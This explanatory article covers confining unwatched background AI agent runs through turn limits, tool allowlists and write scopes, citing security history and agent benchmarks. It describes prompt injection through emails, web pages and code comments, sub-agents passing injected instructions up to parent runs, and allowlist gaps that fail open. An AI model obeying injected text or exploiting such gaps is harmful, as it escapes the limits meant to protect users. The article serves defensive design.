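# Confining background model runs: limits on turns, tools and write access in agent systems

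## Background model runs and the case for confining them

A large language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model requests a tool, such as a file reader or a command line, the program runs the tool and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model stops. Many agent systems now also start background runs, which proceed while the user does something else. For example, one run may search a codebase for the possible location of a bug, while another writes notes for later sessions after each reply. Nobody follows these runs step by step, so the builders of agent systems confine them by limiting how many steps they may take, which tools they may call and what they may write.

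### The agent loop

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give a small example of an agent's work. A user asks it to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. The loop then runs roughly like this:

1. The harness, which is the program around the model, assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
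2. The model responds. Its response may contain plain text, and it may contain one or more tool calls, which are structured requests for the harness to do something. Here it contains a call to the email search, with the name of the event as the search term.
3. The harness checks the call against its rules and, if they allow it, runs the search.
4. The harness adds the search results to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
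5. The model responds again, perhaps with calls to open three of the emails, and some time later with a call to write the text file. The loop ends when a response contains no tool call, or when the harness stops it.

A turn is one model response, including any tool calls in it. A run that opens three emails uses one turn if it opens them all in a single response, and three if it opens each in a separate response.

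The model can affect the mailbox, the disk or anything else in the world only through step 3, so the harness is the natural place to put a limit. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses, nearly all of them for programming work. They start from the formula that an agent is a model plus a harness, and they divide the harness into seven subsystems. Three of these matter for confinement: the loop, which includes the stopping conditions; the tools; and the permissions, which determine what runs, what needs a person's approval and what is forbidden.

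Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, has a loop, a list of messages and one tool, a command line. Its only safety controls are limits on cost and steps. By contrast, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines written policy rules, a second model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox, which is an operating-system boundary that restricts file and network access for every command the agent runs. Even the simplest harness in the sample stops a run that goes on too long, but almost everything else about confinement varies between systems.

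### Runs that nobody watches

A background run is a model run that proceeds while the user does something else, without waiting for the user at each step. Writing memory notes is a common example. While the user reads the agent's reply and types the next question, a separate run reviews the conversation and saves whatever seems worth keeping to persistent memory, which later runs load into their context.

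A sub-agent is a run that another run, called the parent run, starts for one task. The parent run receives the result. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the manual for this feature in the company's coding agent Claude Code, suggests using one to run a test suite and report only the tests that failed. The thousands of lines of test output stay in the sub-agent's context, and the parent run gets a few lines back. An ordinary sub-agent starts without having seen the conversation and works from a task message that the parent run writes.

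A fork is a sub-agent that inherits the parent run's whole conversation and tool list. A programmer who has spent an hour changing a parser might fork the conversation to have unit tests drafted for the changes while continuing to work on the parser. The programmer doesn't have to explain the changes to the fork, as they would to a fresh sub-agent, because the fork already has the conversation. But the fork also has every tool the parent run has, so it is less confined than a sub-agent given fewer tools.

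A parent run can wait for a sub-agent to finish or let it run in the background. In Claude Code, sub-agents started from the main conversation run in the background by default. A session can by default run 20 sub-agents at once, in up to three layers, which is more transcripts than a person busy with their own work will read. Anthropic sets no limit on the total number of sub-agents over a session.

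One problem with running an agent in the background is that people see its errors late. In an ordinary session, a user who sees the agent open the wrong file can interrupt before the next turn. A background sub-agent's result reaches the parent run as a notification in a later turn. By then, a sub-agent that made a mistake has kept building on it until the end of its run, and has already used the tokens and changed the files.

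The other concerns permission. A harness often pauses before a risky tool call and asks the user to approve it, but during a background run the user is either away or at best distracted. Claude Code shows the prompt in the main session with the name of the sub-agent that made the call, and the user can approve or deny the call without stopping the run. But the user has not seen the steps that led to it. An answer that lasts beyond the single call applies to the whole session, including the main conversation, so a hasty approval for one background run widens what every run may do. The alternative is to decide beforehand, and Claude Code has a mode that denies nearly every call that would otherwise prompt the user. Sub-agents other than forks also lack the tool for asking the user questions, so one with an unclear task has to guess or return less than its parent run needed.

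### Limits and instructions

Three limits can confine a background run. A turn limit is the number of turns after which the harness stops a run. A tool allowlist is the list of tools a run may call, and the harness refuses calls to any others. A write scope is the set of files, records and outside systems that a run can change. The harness can enforce the turn limit by counting turns and the allowlist by checking tool names, but enforcing a write scope usually also requires file permissions or a sandbox.

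A prompt can also include an instruction such as "do not modify any files". This takes almost no effort and often works, but unlike a limit, it can't stop a model that fails to follow it. Anthropic gives an example that uses both, a sub-agent that answers questions about a database. Its author tells it in the prompt that it has read-only access and should explain this to anyone who asks for a change. However, its only tool is the command line, where a database client can delete a table as easily as read one. The harness therefore runs a short script before each command to check for words such as INSERT, DELETE and DROP. If the script finds one, the harness blocks the command and returns an error message to the sub-agent. The script, which Anthropic calls a backstop, has nothing to block as long as the model follows the prompt.

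A backstop is desirable because a model can't be relied on to obey every time. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that even a model trained never to do something will avoid it only with some probability, which varies with the input and the surrounding context. They imagine a gatekeeper that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests. If a model followed an instruction that reliably, and its lapses were independent, the chance of at least one lapse over 100 occasions when the instruction mattered would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance would be higher with an attacker, who would look for the cases where the model fails.

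An enforced limit can also go wrong, because it applies what somebody wrote down, which may not be what they meant. The script in the database example would also block a harmless query that searched a log for the word "update". But it would do so every time, and whoever maintains the script can read it to see why. Builders seem to be moving towards enforced limits. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight harnesses as they stood in April 2026 with the same eight in July, and found rules of behaviour moving from prompts into configuration. This is weak evidence that the builders had found instructions inadequate, because source code does not show their reasons.

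### The case for confinement

Models make ordinary mistakes, such as misreading the task or editing the wrong file because it resembles the right one. They are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text that a model reads steers it into following someone else's instructions. The text might be in an email, a web page or a code comment, and whoever put it there does not need access to the user's computer.

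Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an agent is often supposed to take instructions from the material it reads, which makes attacks that plant instructions there harder to stop. An agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, may read there that the issue depends on a second one and decide to summarise both. An agent also learns to operate an unfamiliar tool by reading its documentation. These cases differ from an attack in where the text came from and how far it changes the task, and present systems have trouble establishing where text came from. Building a model that obeyed nothing in its data would not be enough either, because the model would still have to reason from that data, and whoever wrote the data would still have some influence on what the model does next.

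The case for confining background runs can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model can err, and text that it reads can steer it.
2. When nobody watches a run, correction comes late.
3. A run's authority, meaning everything it is able to read, change or send, bounds the harm it can do.
4. So a run's authority should match its task.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, since better models make fewer errors but nobody claims they make none. How much the second premise matters depends on what the run can change. A bad search that is corrected late wastes some minutes and tokens, but a deleted database may be impossible to restore by then.

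The third premise is nearly a definition, but it covers only the harm a sub-agent does directly. A sub-agent also reports to its parent run, which may act on the report with much greater authority. Even a sub-agent that can only read could pick up an injected instruction from a web page and pass it on in its summary. To reduce this risk, Claude Code scans each sub-agent's final report for text that imitates the harness's own messages and adds a header stating that nothing inside carries the user's authority. Anthropic says the scan does not judge whether content is malicious and is no substitute for restricting what a sub-agent can reach. The limits on the parent run bound the harm that comes through the report.

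The conclusion also assumes that the drawbacks of narrowing a run's authority are smaller than the harm it prevents, which the premises do not establish. The main objections are to this assumption. Engineers reached the same conclusion about ordinary programs half a century ago, and that history makes the objections easier to weigh.

### Least privilege, the confinement problem and the confused deputy

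This conclusion is called the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, wrote that every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their first reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. The same reasoning applies to background runs. A sub-agent that searches a codebase doesn't need to delete files, and removing that ability protects against a mistaken command as much as one planted by an attacker.

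The word "confinement" has historically had a narrower meaning. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. Even if the system prevents all unauthorised access, the program can still harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to its owner. Lampson limited the confinement problem to leaks, partly because bad work produces wrong outputs that the customer can see, while a leak generally leaves no sign. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary likewise defines confinement as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information.

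Confining a background run means preventing damage as well as leaks, but much of Lampson's analysis still applies. He observed that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, not a property of the program itself. He did not promise that a program that works unconfined would still work when confined. He considered total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program, and judged it sufficient to stop leaks but "quite impractical". A more usable rule was that when a confined program calls another that the customer does not trust, the second must be confined too. For agents, this means that a sub-agent's limits must also apply to any sub-agents it starts.

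He also required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next, because a program with memory can collect data now and hand it over later. A run that writes memory notes breaks that rule by design. It can be confined in other respects, but its notes will reach runs with different limits and readers.

Lampson worried about a program whose owner might be dishonest. *The Confused Deputy*, published by Hardy in 1988, describes how a program written in good faith can do harm. The story, which Hardy called nearly true, took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler was installed in a system directory and had permission to write files there, because it kept its own records in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed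 the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy found no one clearly to blame. The compiler could hardly check for forbidden names, because the directory's name did not exist when the compiler's programmers wrote the code, and a user may have a good reason to send output to another directory. The problem was that the compiler acted for the user with authority the user did not have. Hardy concluded that systems need capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each give access to one object. With capabilities, a user who wants output in a file must give the compiler a ticket for that file, so a user without a ticket for the billing records could not have sent output there.

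An agent that reads a stranger's email while it has access to its user's mailbox is vulnerable in the same way as the compiler, but much more so. It takes in whole pages of outside text instead of a single file name, and any sentence might affect what it does next.

### What a language model changes

All three of these ideas assume that one can tell what a program is for. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with apps on an Android phone. An app has a more or less fixed purpose, its developer declares which permissions it needs, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the declaration is reasonable. An agent has no such developer and no such code. They write that the model "represents all possible programs at once", because it can compute almost any function that someone asks for in a sentence. Without a task to narrow it down, the least set of privileges for such a model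 would be every privilege there is.

The stronger of the two main objections to confinement is that nobody can specify in advance what a task will need. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The agent should be allowed only to open that page and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. The harness could wipe the agent's context and work out a new policy from a clean start, which is safe but discards what the agent had learned. Or it could adjust the old policy while text from strangers is still in the context, but that text might influence the adjustment.

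In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) favour least privilege but concede much of this. They write that plans change as an agent learns new facts, and that hand-written access rules soon stop fitting. They propose keeping the user's personal data with one lasting agent that has no direct contact with outside services, and creating a short-lived agent for each task. The short-lived agent gets only the data the task requires and ends when the task does. A separate component estimates which data each task requires, under a policy that adapts to how earlier tasks turned out. This mostly shifts the specification problem to that component, which can itself be wrong, so Zhang and colleagues keep a layer of fixed rules behind it.

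The objection has less force against background runs than against agents in general. A user may ask an agent for anything, but a run that writes memory notes has the same job every time, and a code-review sub-agent comes with a file that describes its purpose and can list its tools. Such runs are close to apps, and they have a developer. The model behind them can still compute anything, but their purpose is known before they start. The objection still applies in full to general-purpose sub-agents, which exist to take whatever task the parent run gives them.

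The other objection is that narrow runs do worse work. A run that lacks a tool may take a longer route or give up, and one that starts without the conversation may misjudge what the user wanted. Anthropic advises keeping a task in the main conversation when it needs frequent back-and-forth or when its phases share a lot of context, and recommends forks for tasks where any other sub-agent would need too much background to be useful. The vendor offers no measurements, but its advice acknowledges that isolation has drawbacks. The evidence that follows concerns how large those drawbacks are and how often people can specify a task's needs well enough.

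## Limits on the number of turns

A turn limit is the easiest of the three limits to enforce, because the harness only has to count turns. In Claude Code, whoever defines a sub-agent can set this limit in the optional maxTurns field. The limit mainly protects against runs that would never finish. For example, a sub-agent might keep rerunning a failing test after small changes that don't fix it, and in a background run nobody is there to interrupt it.

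### What a turn limit counts

Since one response can contain several tool calls, a limit of T turns with at most c calls in each allows up to T × c calls. For example, a run with 15 turns and at most 4 calls per turn can make up to 60 calls. If the harness sets no maximum for c, the turn limit alone does not cap the number of calls. Calls also vary widely in size, since one command might print a single line of a file while another starts a program that runs for an hour.

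Harnesses can limit other quantities too, and each limit leaves something different open:

| Limit on | What the harness counts | What stays open |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Turns | Model responses in one run | Calls per response, and how long each call takes |
| Tool calls | Calls that the harness carries out | What each call does, and how much the model writes between calls |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | Commands that run for hours without using the model |
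| Money | Tokens at the provider's prices | The same commands, unless the harness also prices computer time |
| Clock time | Time since the run started | How much the run does in that time |
| Nesting depth | Layers of sub-agents below the main conversation | The number of runs in each layer |
| Concurrent runs | Runs active at the same moment | The total number of runs over a session |

The number of turns is a poor guide to the number of tokens a run uses. Tokens are the fragments of text by which providers measure and charge for a model's work. The harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, so later turns cost more than early ones. If each turn adds *a* tokens to the conversation, the model reads a + 2a + … + Ta = aT(T + 1)/2 tokens over T turns. At 2,000 tokens per turn, the model reads 110,000 tokens in a 10-turn run and 420,000 in a 20-turn run, so doubling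 the number of turns nearly quadruples the tokens read. The bill usually grows more slowly, because providers charge less for text they have cached from an earlier request and harnesses such as Claude Code shorten the conversation when the context fills up.

A token limit does not directly limit spending either. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ten different models, each with a budget of 5 million tokens per run. The average run cost $0.81 with GLM 5.3 Flash and $29.02 with Claude Opus 5. Part of the gap comes from differences in price per token, and the rest comes from how much of the budget each agent used.

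Turns don't measure time either. A background sub-agent in Claude Code can start a command in one turn and leave it running after that turn ends, and the harness notifies the sub-agent when the command finishes.

Papers can also mean different things by "turn", so their published limits may not be directly comparable. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of research agents, uses the word for one question in a series and sets a separate limit on the steps an agent may take to answer each question. A "five-turn" task in *EpiBench* could therefore involve 50 steps.

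### What happens at the limit

When a sub-agent reaches its turn limit, the harness can simply return an error to the parent run. The error indicates that the task failed, but the parent run loses whatever the sub-agent had found and may start the same search again.

Claude Code instead returns the output so far and marks it as partial. Without the mark, unfinished work can look finished. Suppose a sub-agent has to check 40 files for calls to an old function, and the limit stops it after 25. Its last message might be "no calls found so far", and a parent run that treated this as the final answer could delete a function that the other 15 files still use. Anthropic added the mark in Claude Code version 2.1.246.

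Another approach is to allow one response beyond the limit, as in EpiBench, where an agent that has used up its steps on a question uses the extra response to summarise what it has found and give an answer. This gives the parent something it can use from many stopped runs, but the agent may guess. For a search sub-agent, the final prompt would need to ask for a list of what it has and hasn't checked as well as an answer.

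Sonthalia and colleagues used a stricter rule. Their harness ended a run when its budget ran out and scored whatever was in the output file. If the file was missing or incomplete, the harness filled the gaps with uninformative default answers. An agent that waited until the end to save could lose everything, so it was safer to save a rough version early and improve it later. A sub-agent that edits code faces the same risk. If it reaches the limit after renaming a function but before updating the calls to that function, the code will stay broken even if the sub-agent returns a summary.

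### Resuming a stopped run

In Claude Code, the parent run can resume a sub-agent that stopped at its turn limit. The sub-agent keeps its whole conversation, including earlier tool calls and results. Anthropic describes a resumption as a new run under the same identifier, but does not specify whether the turn count resets.

It is safer to assume that the turn count restarts each time a sub-agent is resumed. In that case, maxTurns limits each run, not the whole task. A sub-agent with a limit of 15 turns can take 60 if the parent run resumes it three times, and the parent run, which is itself a model, determines how many times that happens. To limit the whole task, the harness would have to keep a single count across all of the task's runs.

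The limit is still useful because when the sub-agent stops after 15 turns, the parent run can read the partial output and decide whether to continue. But the parent run may be just as wrong about the task as the sub-agent, especially if it wrote the unclear instructions that caused the problem.

Claude Code puts stronger limits on restarting a sub-agent in two cases. Its built-in sub-agents for searching a codebase and for researching a plan return no identifier, so the parent run can't resume them and has to start a new one. If a user stops a sub-agent by hand, Claude Code blocks messages from the model that would restart it, at least while that sub-agent remains in the panel on the user's screen.

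### Nesting and the total number of turns

A limit on each run says little about the total when runs can start other runs. Claude Code enforces its default limit of three layers by removing the tool for starting sub-agents at the third, so a sub-agent there has to do its work itself. (A fork at that depth still has the tool in its list, but gets an error if it calls it.)

Suppose the main conversation starts 4 sub-agents, each of those starts 4 more, and each of those starts another 4. With a fan-out of b and d layers, the number of sub-agents is

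b + b² + … + bᵈ = b(bᵈ − 1)/(b − 1),

which for b = 4 and d = 3 gives 4 + 16 + 64 = 84. If each may take 15 turns, the whole tree may take 84 × 15 = 1,260 turns, even though nobody wrote down a number larger than 15. With up to 4 tool calls in a turn, that allows 5,040 calls.

The fan-out of 4 is an assumption, and neither the turn limit nor the depth limit enforces it. If every run above the bottom layer started one sub-agent per turn for 15 turns, the system would create 15 + 225 + 3,375 = 3,615 sub-agents, which would use 54,225 turns. No sensible task would need this many, but a badly worded instruction to "delegate each item" could start to produce them.

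Claude Code's limit of 20 concurrent sub-agents helps with such a burst. When 20 are running, any attempt to start another fails with an error message that includes an instruction not to retry. In the example with a fan-out of 4, the first two layers contain 20 sub-agents, so if all of them were active together, the third layer could not start until some had finished. But a tree that grew more slowly might never reach the limit, and Anthropic sets no maximum on the total per session. The limit also does not block forks that the user starts by hand or finished sub-agents that are resumed, although a resumed sub-agent still takes up a place. It does not apply at all in sessions that use a setting called ultracode.

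Only a shared budget firmly limits the total number of turns. The harness counts the turns from every run in the tree against one limit. With a pool of 300 turns, the tree stops at 300 whether it has 5 runs or 84. Sonthalia and colleagues did something similar with tokens. If an agent wrote a script that called the model, those calls counted against the same 5 million tokens as the agent's own responses. But one sub-agent stuck in a loop can use up the turns the others need, so it makes sense to limit each run as well.

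### Cost, persistence and severity

A turn limit bounds what a run costs and how long a mistake can continue, but not how severe the mistake is. One tool call can delete a directory or send a customer list to the wrong address, and a sub-agent limited to one turn can do either as thoroughly as one limited to 100.

A turn limit reduces the number of opportunities for a destructive error. Suppose, for illustration, that each turn has an independent 0.1% chance of such an error. The chance of at least one is then about 9.5% over 100 turns (1 − 0.999^100) and about 2% over 20. The limit does not reduce the damage an error does when it happens, and to reduce that, the builder has to restrict the tools or the write scope.

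Some harms accumulate the longer a run continues. A sub-agent that misreads a style guide and reformats one file per turn does five times as much damage in 50 turns as in 10. The same is true of a run that an injected instruction has diverted into collecting information piece by piece. A turn limit bounds this kind of damage, though the bound also depends on how many calls fit into each turn.

### Choosing a limit

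A higher turn limit lets slow runs succeed but also uses more turns on runs that never will. In an invented example, 80 of 100 runs of the same task succeed after 6 turns, 15 succeed after 20 turns, and 5 never finish.

| Limit | Successes | Turns used | Turns per success |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| 6 turns | 80 | 600 | 7.5 |
| 20 turns | 95 | 880 | 9.3 |
| 100 turns | 95 | 1,280 | 13.5 |

At a limit of 6, all 100 runs use 6 turns each. At a limit of 20, the quick runs use a total of 480 turns, the slow ones 300 and the hopeless ones 100. Raising the limit to 100 has no benefit and adds 80 turns to each of the 5 hopeless runs.

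The best choice between 6 and 20 turns depends on how valuable a success is. The higher limit gains 15 successes for 280 extra turns, or about 19 turns each. That is probably worthwhile if a failed run leaves a programmer searching by hand for ten minutes, but it may not be if the run writes notes that the next session can do without.

The example also shows why it is risky to find the limit by raising it gradually. No run finishes between turns 7 and 19, so a builder who tried a limit of 8, then 10, would see the cost rise with no gain and might settle on 6. It is better to let a sample of runs go on for much longer than necessary, record when each one finishes, and choose the limit from that record.

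Resuming stopped runs does not by itself reduce the total number of turns. If the harness stops every run at turn 6 and the parent run resumes the 20 unfinished ones for up to 14 more turns, the total is again 880. If the parent run has to restart those 20 from the beginning with a limit of 20, the total rises to 1,000. Stopping at turn 6 saves turns only if the parent run drops some of the unfinished runs. Dropping just the 5 that would fail would save 70 turns. But the other 15 would succeed if resumed, so a parent run that dropped all 20 would get the same results as with the lower limit.

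### Experiments with different limits

Measured curves tend to rise steeply and then level off, as in the invented example. EpiBench contains 102 series of questions, most of them four to six questions long, about figures and tables in scientific papers that the agent has to find itself. The agent succeeds on a series only if it answers every question correctly. Dong and colleagues ran the test with limits of 5, 10 and 15 tool calls per question. The success rate rose between 5 and 10 calls for all the models they tested, and hardly changed between 10 and 15. Failures caused by the limit fell sharply over the first interval and only slightly over the second.

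They conclude that beyond a moderate budget, the remaining failures have other causes, such as misreading a figure or failing to combine evidence from several papers. The main results, with a limit of 10, fit this explanation. The best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded on 39.6% of the series, compared with 85.1% for two human experts who used the same tools. Extra steps would not close most of that gap.

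EpiBench also gives a reason not to base a limit on the shortest possible solution. For each series, it records a minimal path, the smallest set of tool calls that would produce the answers. On the series they got right, the human experts made 1.01 times as many calls as the minimal path, GPT-5.2 made 1.3 times as many, and Grok-4.1 made about three times as many. A limit set 50% above the minimal path would have been enough for GPT-5.2 on average, but would have stopped many of Grok-4.1's successful attempts.

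The differences between models are just as large for office work. Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *OfficeTown*, tested agents on 406 professional assignments, such as comparing two ways of clamping a workpiece in an editable spreadsheet. They scored each result against a list of weighted criteria and plotted the average score at 8, 16, 24, 32 and 48 turns. A run added nothing to the score until it had ended. The models needed very different numbers of turns to reach an average score of 40 out of 100:

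| Model | Turns to reach an average score of 40 |
| :- | -: |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 42 |

A score of 40 is far from a usable result. On the strict measure, where an assignment passes only if it meets every required criterion, Kimi-K2.5 passed 4.9% of the assignments and Astra 74.4%. The researchers also appear to have read the curves off recorded runs at each turn count, rather than running the models separately under each limit. The curves therefore show how many turns the models took without these limits, and a model that knew it had only 16 turns might have worked differently.

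Models with the same success rate can need different numbers of turns, so success rates alone don't show a builder what limit to set. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models try to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported on GitHub. Each model had 64 runs, with a limit of 160 turns per run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 68.8%, but Sonnet took an average of 21 turns and Gemini 37. A limit of 30 turns would have interfered much more with Gemini than with Sonnet. A sub-agent's limit therefore needs checking again whenever its model changes. In Claude Code, the model can change without anyone editing the sub-agent's file, because by default a sub-agent uses the model of the conversation that started it.

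These results all come from scored tasks. None covers the small jobs that background runs typically do, such as finding a function or writing a note, so the exact points where scores level off don't carry over to those jobs.

*Agent in a Bottle* comes closest to measuring how much a limit harms results. In each of three tasks, agents had to label between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, for instance by judging whether a product matched a shopper's search. Ten models attempted each task twice, with 5 million tokens and 10 hours per attempt. This budget was much too small for the model to look at every item, so the agent had to build something that needed less computation, such as a small program or a small trained model. Of the 60 runs, 21 hit the token limit, and 8 of those had not delivered the output file. The other 39 ended because the agent declared the task complete, so the time limit never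 stopped a run.

Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 stopped runs with the same stated budget, but did not end them when the tokens ran out. Some results improved substantially. Claude Opus 5's average on recognising AI-written text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.713 to 0.929. GPT 5.6 Sol's average on extracting product details rose from 0.184 to about 0.386. Some improvement was to be expected by luck alone, because only the stopped runs got a second attempt and 8 of them had delivered nothing the first time.

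After the repeats, 47 of the 60 runs still scored clearly below what the same model achieved when it judged a sample of items one by one, compared with 48 before. The budget did not hold back most runs. One agent, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, opened the input file with a tool that showed only the first 49 lines. It overlooked the warning that there was more, handed in 49 answers out of millions, and stopped with about 4.95 million tokens left, a failure that no upper limit can correct.

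### Whether a model can predict what it needs

A fixed limit allows every run the same number of turns. If a model could estimate how much more work a task needed, the harness could set a separate budget for each run or end a hopeless one early. Lin and colleagues tested whether five models could make such estimates on four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that need several searches, the SWE-bench bugs and a warehouse simulation.

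The researchers first recorded each run without enforcing a budget. They then replayed it to the same model one turn at a time, asking at each point how much budget the rest of the task would take. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible. The run was already complete, so the researchers knew the right answer. Replaying also kept the tokens used for estimating separate from those used for the task.

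The models' ranges were mostly wrong. On SWE-bench, they contained the true figure between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model, and the best result on any task was 50.2%. All the models guessed too low more often than too high. A model's success rate correlated only weakly, at about 0.35, with the quality of its estimates. A harness that used a model's own estimate as the limit would cut off many good runs.

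The simpler judgement of whether the task was still possible was more useful, but the models were slow to predict failure. On runs that ended in failure, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They switched to predicting failure in large numbers only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, the researchers calculated that stopping each run at its first "impossible" prediction would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens that failed runs used, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were largest for GPT-5.2 and smallest for Claude Opus 4.7. False alarms made up 6.6% of GPT-5.2's predictions on successful runs and 2.2% of Opus's. A run receives a prediction at every turn, so if false alarms had occurred at random, long runs would have had many chances to get one. The modest drop in the success rate suggests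 that the false alarms were concentrated in a small number of runs.

Whether the trade is worthwhile again depends on the value of a success. In the invented example, an unfinished run at turn 6 has a 75% chance of succeeding if it gets another 14 turns, so stopping it makes sense only if a success is worth less than 14/0.75, or about 19 turns. If a warning from the model lowered that estimate to 10%, stopping would make sense for any success worth less than 140 turns. A later warning saves less because fewer turns remain. A harness that used such warnings in live runs would also use compute to ask the model for them.

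Training improves these judgements, though mostly for the task used in training. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate budgets for the box-pushing puzzle. Its accuracy at judging whether the task was possible rose from 25.5% to about 90%, but its ranges still contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Trained estimators kept between 17% and 36% of their score when moved to a different kind of task. This loss matters less for a background run that does the same job thousands of times than for a general-purpose sub-agent. For a repeated job, though, a record of how long past runs took might be nearly as good, and collecting it takes no extra work.

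### Telling the model its limit

There is only weak evidence that just telling an agent how many turns it has makes much difference. The intuitive reason to tell it is that people plan a job differently when they have an hour than when they have a week.

The most detailed test is by Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent carries out requests by writing short programs, and told the agent its total and remaining budget at every turn. With a budget of 36 turns, an untrained Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters completed 37% of the tasks in time, and one with 4 billion completed 19%. When the budget was in tokens, the larger model stayed within it in fewer than half of its attempts. They conclude that stating a budget in the prompt is not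 enough to make an agent keep to it or succeed within it.

The researchers then trained the models with ten rewards that took the budget into account and one that rewarded only success at the task. The models received the budget messages in every case. The better budget rewards raised both the success rate within the budget and the share of runs that kept to it, and the improvement carried over to budgets and tasks not seen in training. One of the simplest rewards, which gave nothing for any run that exceeded the budget, came within 3.3 percentage points of the best method on average. Ending the training runs at the budget did worse, with an average gap of 7.6 points, perhaps because the model never saw the results of exceeding it. A fixed penalty for exceeding the budget produced the highest share of runs that kept to it but reduced success somewhat, and the researchers suggest that the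 penalty may have made the models hesitant near the limit.

These results don't settle whether telling a model about its limit helps, because every model in the comparison received the message. It is also unclear whether the limit caused a low score, because a small model may fail a task however many turns it has. Lamb and colleagues cite *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which found that allowing a search agent more tool calls did not by itself improve its performance. Reporting the total and remaining budget could help large models, but it was combined with strategies for planning and checking the work, so its own contribution is hard to judge.

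Stronger models also have trouble staying within limits. In *Agent in a Bottle*, the instructions said that the harness would end the run at the limit, and the agents could check their remaining tokens and time whenever they liked. Eight runs still ended without an output file, and four of these used GPT 5.6 Sol, an expensive frontier model. In one of the four, a summary of the model's reasoning mentioned "keeping an eye on the budget", but the agent then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another, and the budget ran out soon afterwards. Checking the remaining budget before a tool call helps little if that call can use all of it.

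A message about the limit adds a few tokens and probably doesn't lower the success rate, so there is a reasonable case for including one. The harness should still enforce the limit, and it can take several measures that don't depend on the model tracking its budget. For example, it can reserve one response for a final summary and check the remaining budget while a script is running instead of waiting for the call to end.

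A model may respond to a turn limit by doing more in each turn. Lamb and colleagues advised all their models to combine several app calls in one step where possible. The model trained only for success made about one call per step whatever its budget. Three of the models trained to respect a budget made about 1.9 calls per step when they had 10 steps, and between 1.5 and 1.6 when they had 32. This efficiency helps to explain why they succeeded more often, but it also means that 10 turns allowed around 19 calls. A builder who sets a turn limit to restrict what a run does, and not only what it costs, should therefore also limit the number of tool calls.

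## Limits on which tools a run can call

A limit on tools restricts how much damage a single call can do, which a turn limit does not. If none of a sub-agent's tools can send email, it can't send any, whatever it has read. Working out what each tool makes possible is hard because a tool's name is a poor guide.

### Allowlists, denylists and inheritance

A sub-agent's tools come from a pool P, normally the set of tools its parent run has. The sub-agent can inherit the whole pool, be limited to the tools in the pool that are on an allowlist A (P ∩ A), or get every tool in the pool except those on a denylist D (P − D).

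In Anthropic's Claude Code, a sub-agent inherits every tool available to sub-agents unless its author sets an allowlist, a denylist or both. If both are set, Claude Code removes the denied tools first and then applies the allowlist to the rest, so a tool on both lists is unavailable.

Allowlists and denylists behave differently when new tools are added. Suppose a team wants a sub-agent that can't change anything, and denies it the two tools for writing files. Later, a colleague connects the project's issue tracker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside services offer tools to agents. One of the new tools closes issues, and the sub-agent inherits it although nobody edited the sub-agent's file. The denylist has failed open, meaning an oversight left the run with more authority than anyone intended. An allowlist would have failed closed, because the sub-agent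 would lack the new tool until somebody added it to the list.

A misspelt tool name in an allowlist leaves the sub-agent without that tool, and if no entry matches a real tool, Claude Code usually refuses to start the sub-agent. A misspelt name in a denylist leaves the sub-agent with the tool its author meant to remove. Misspelling the field name is worse, because Claude Code ignores fields it doesn't recognise and reports this only in a debug log. If an author lists three tools under "tool" instead of "tools", the sub-agent gets every available tool.

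Even an allowlist can allow unintended tools if its entries are broad. In Claude Code, one entry can cover every tool from an MCP server, and it would also cover any tool that the server's owner adds later. Claude Code also ignores names in parentheses after the Agent tool in a sub-agent's file, so an entry meant to let the sub-agent start only "worker" and "researcher" sub-agents doesn't impose that limit. An entry in the same style meant to deny only the command "git push" removes access to the whole command line, which at least errs on the safe side.

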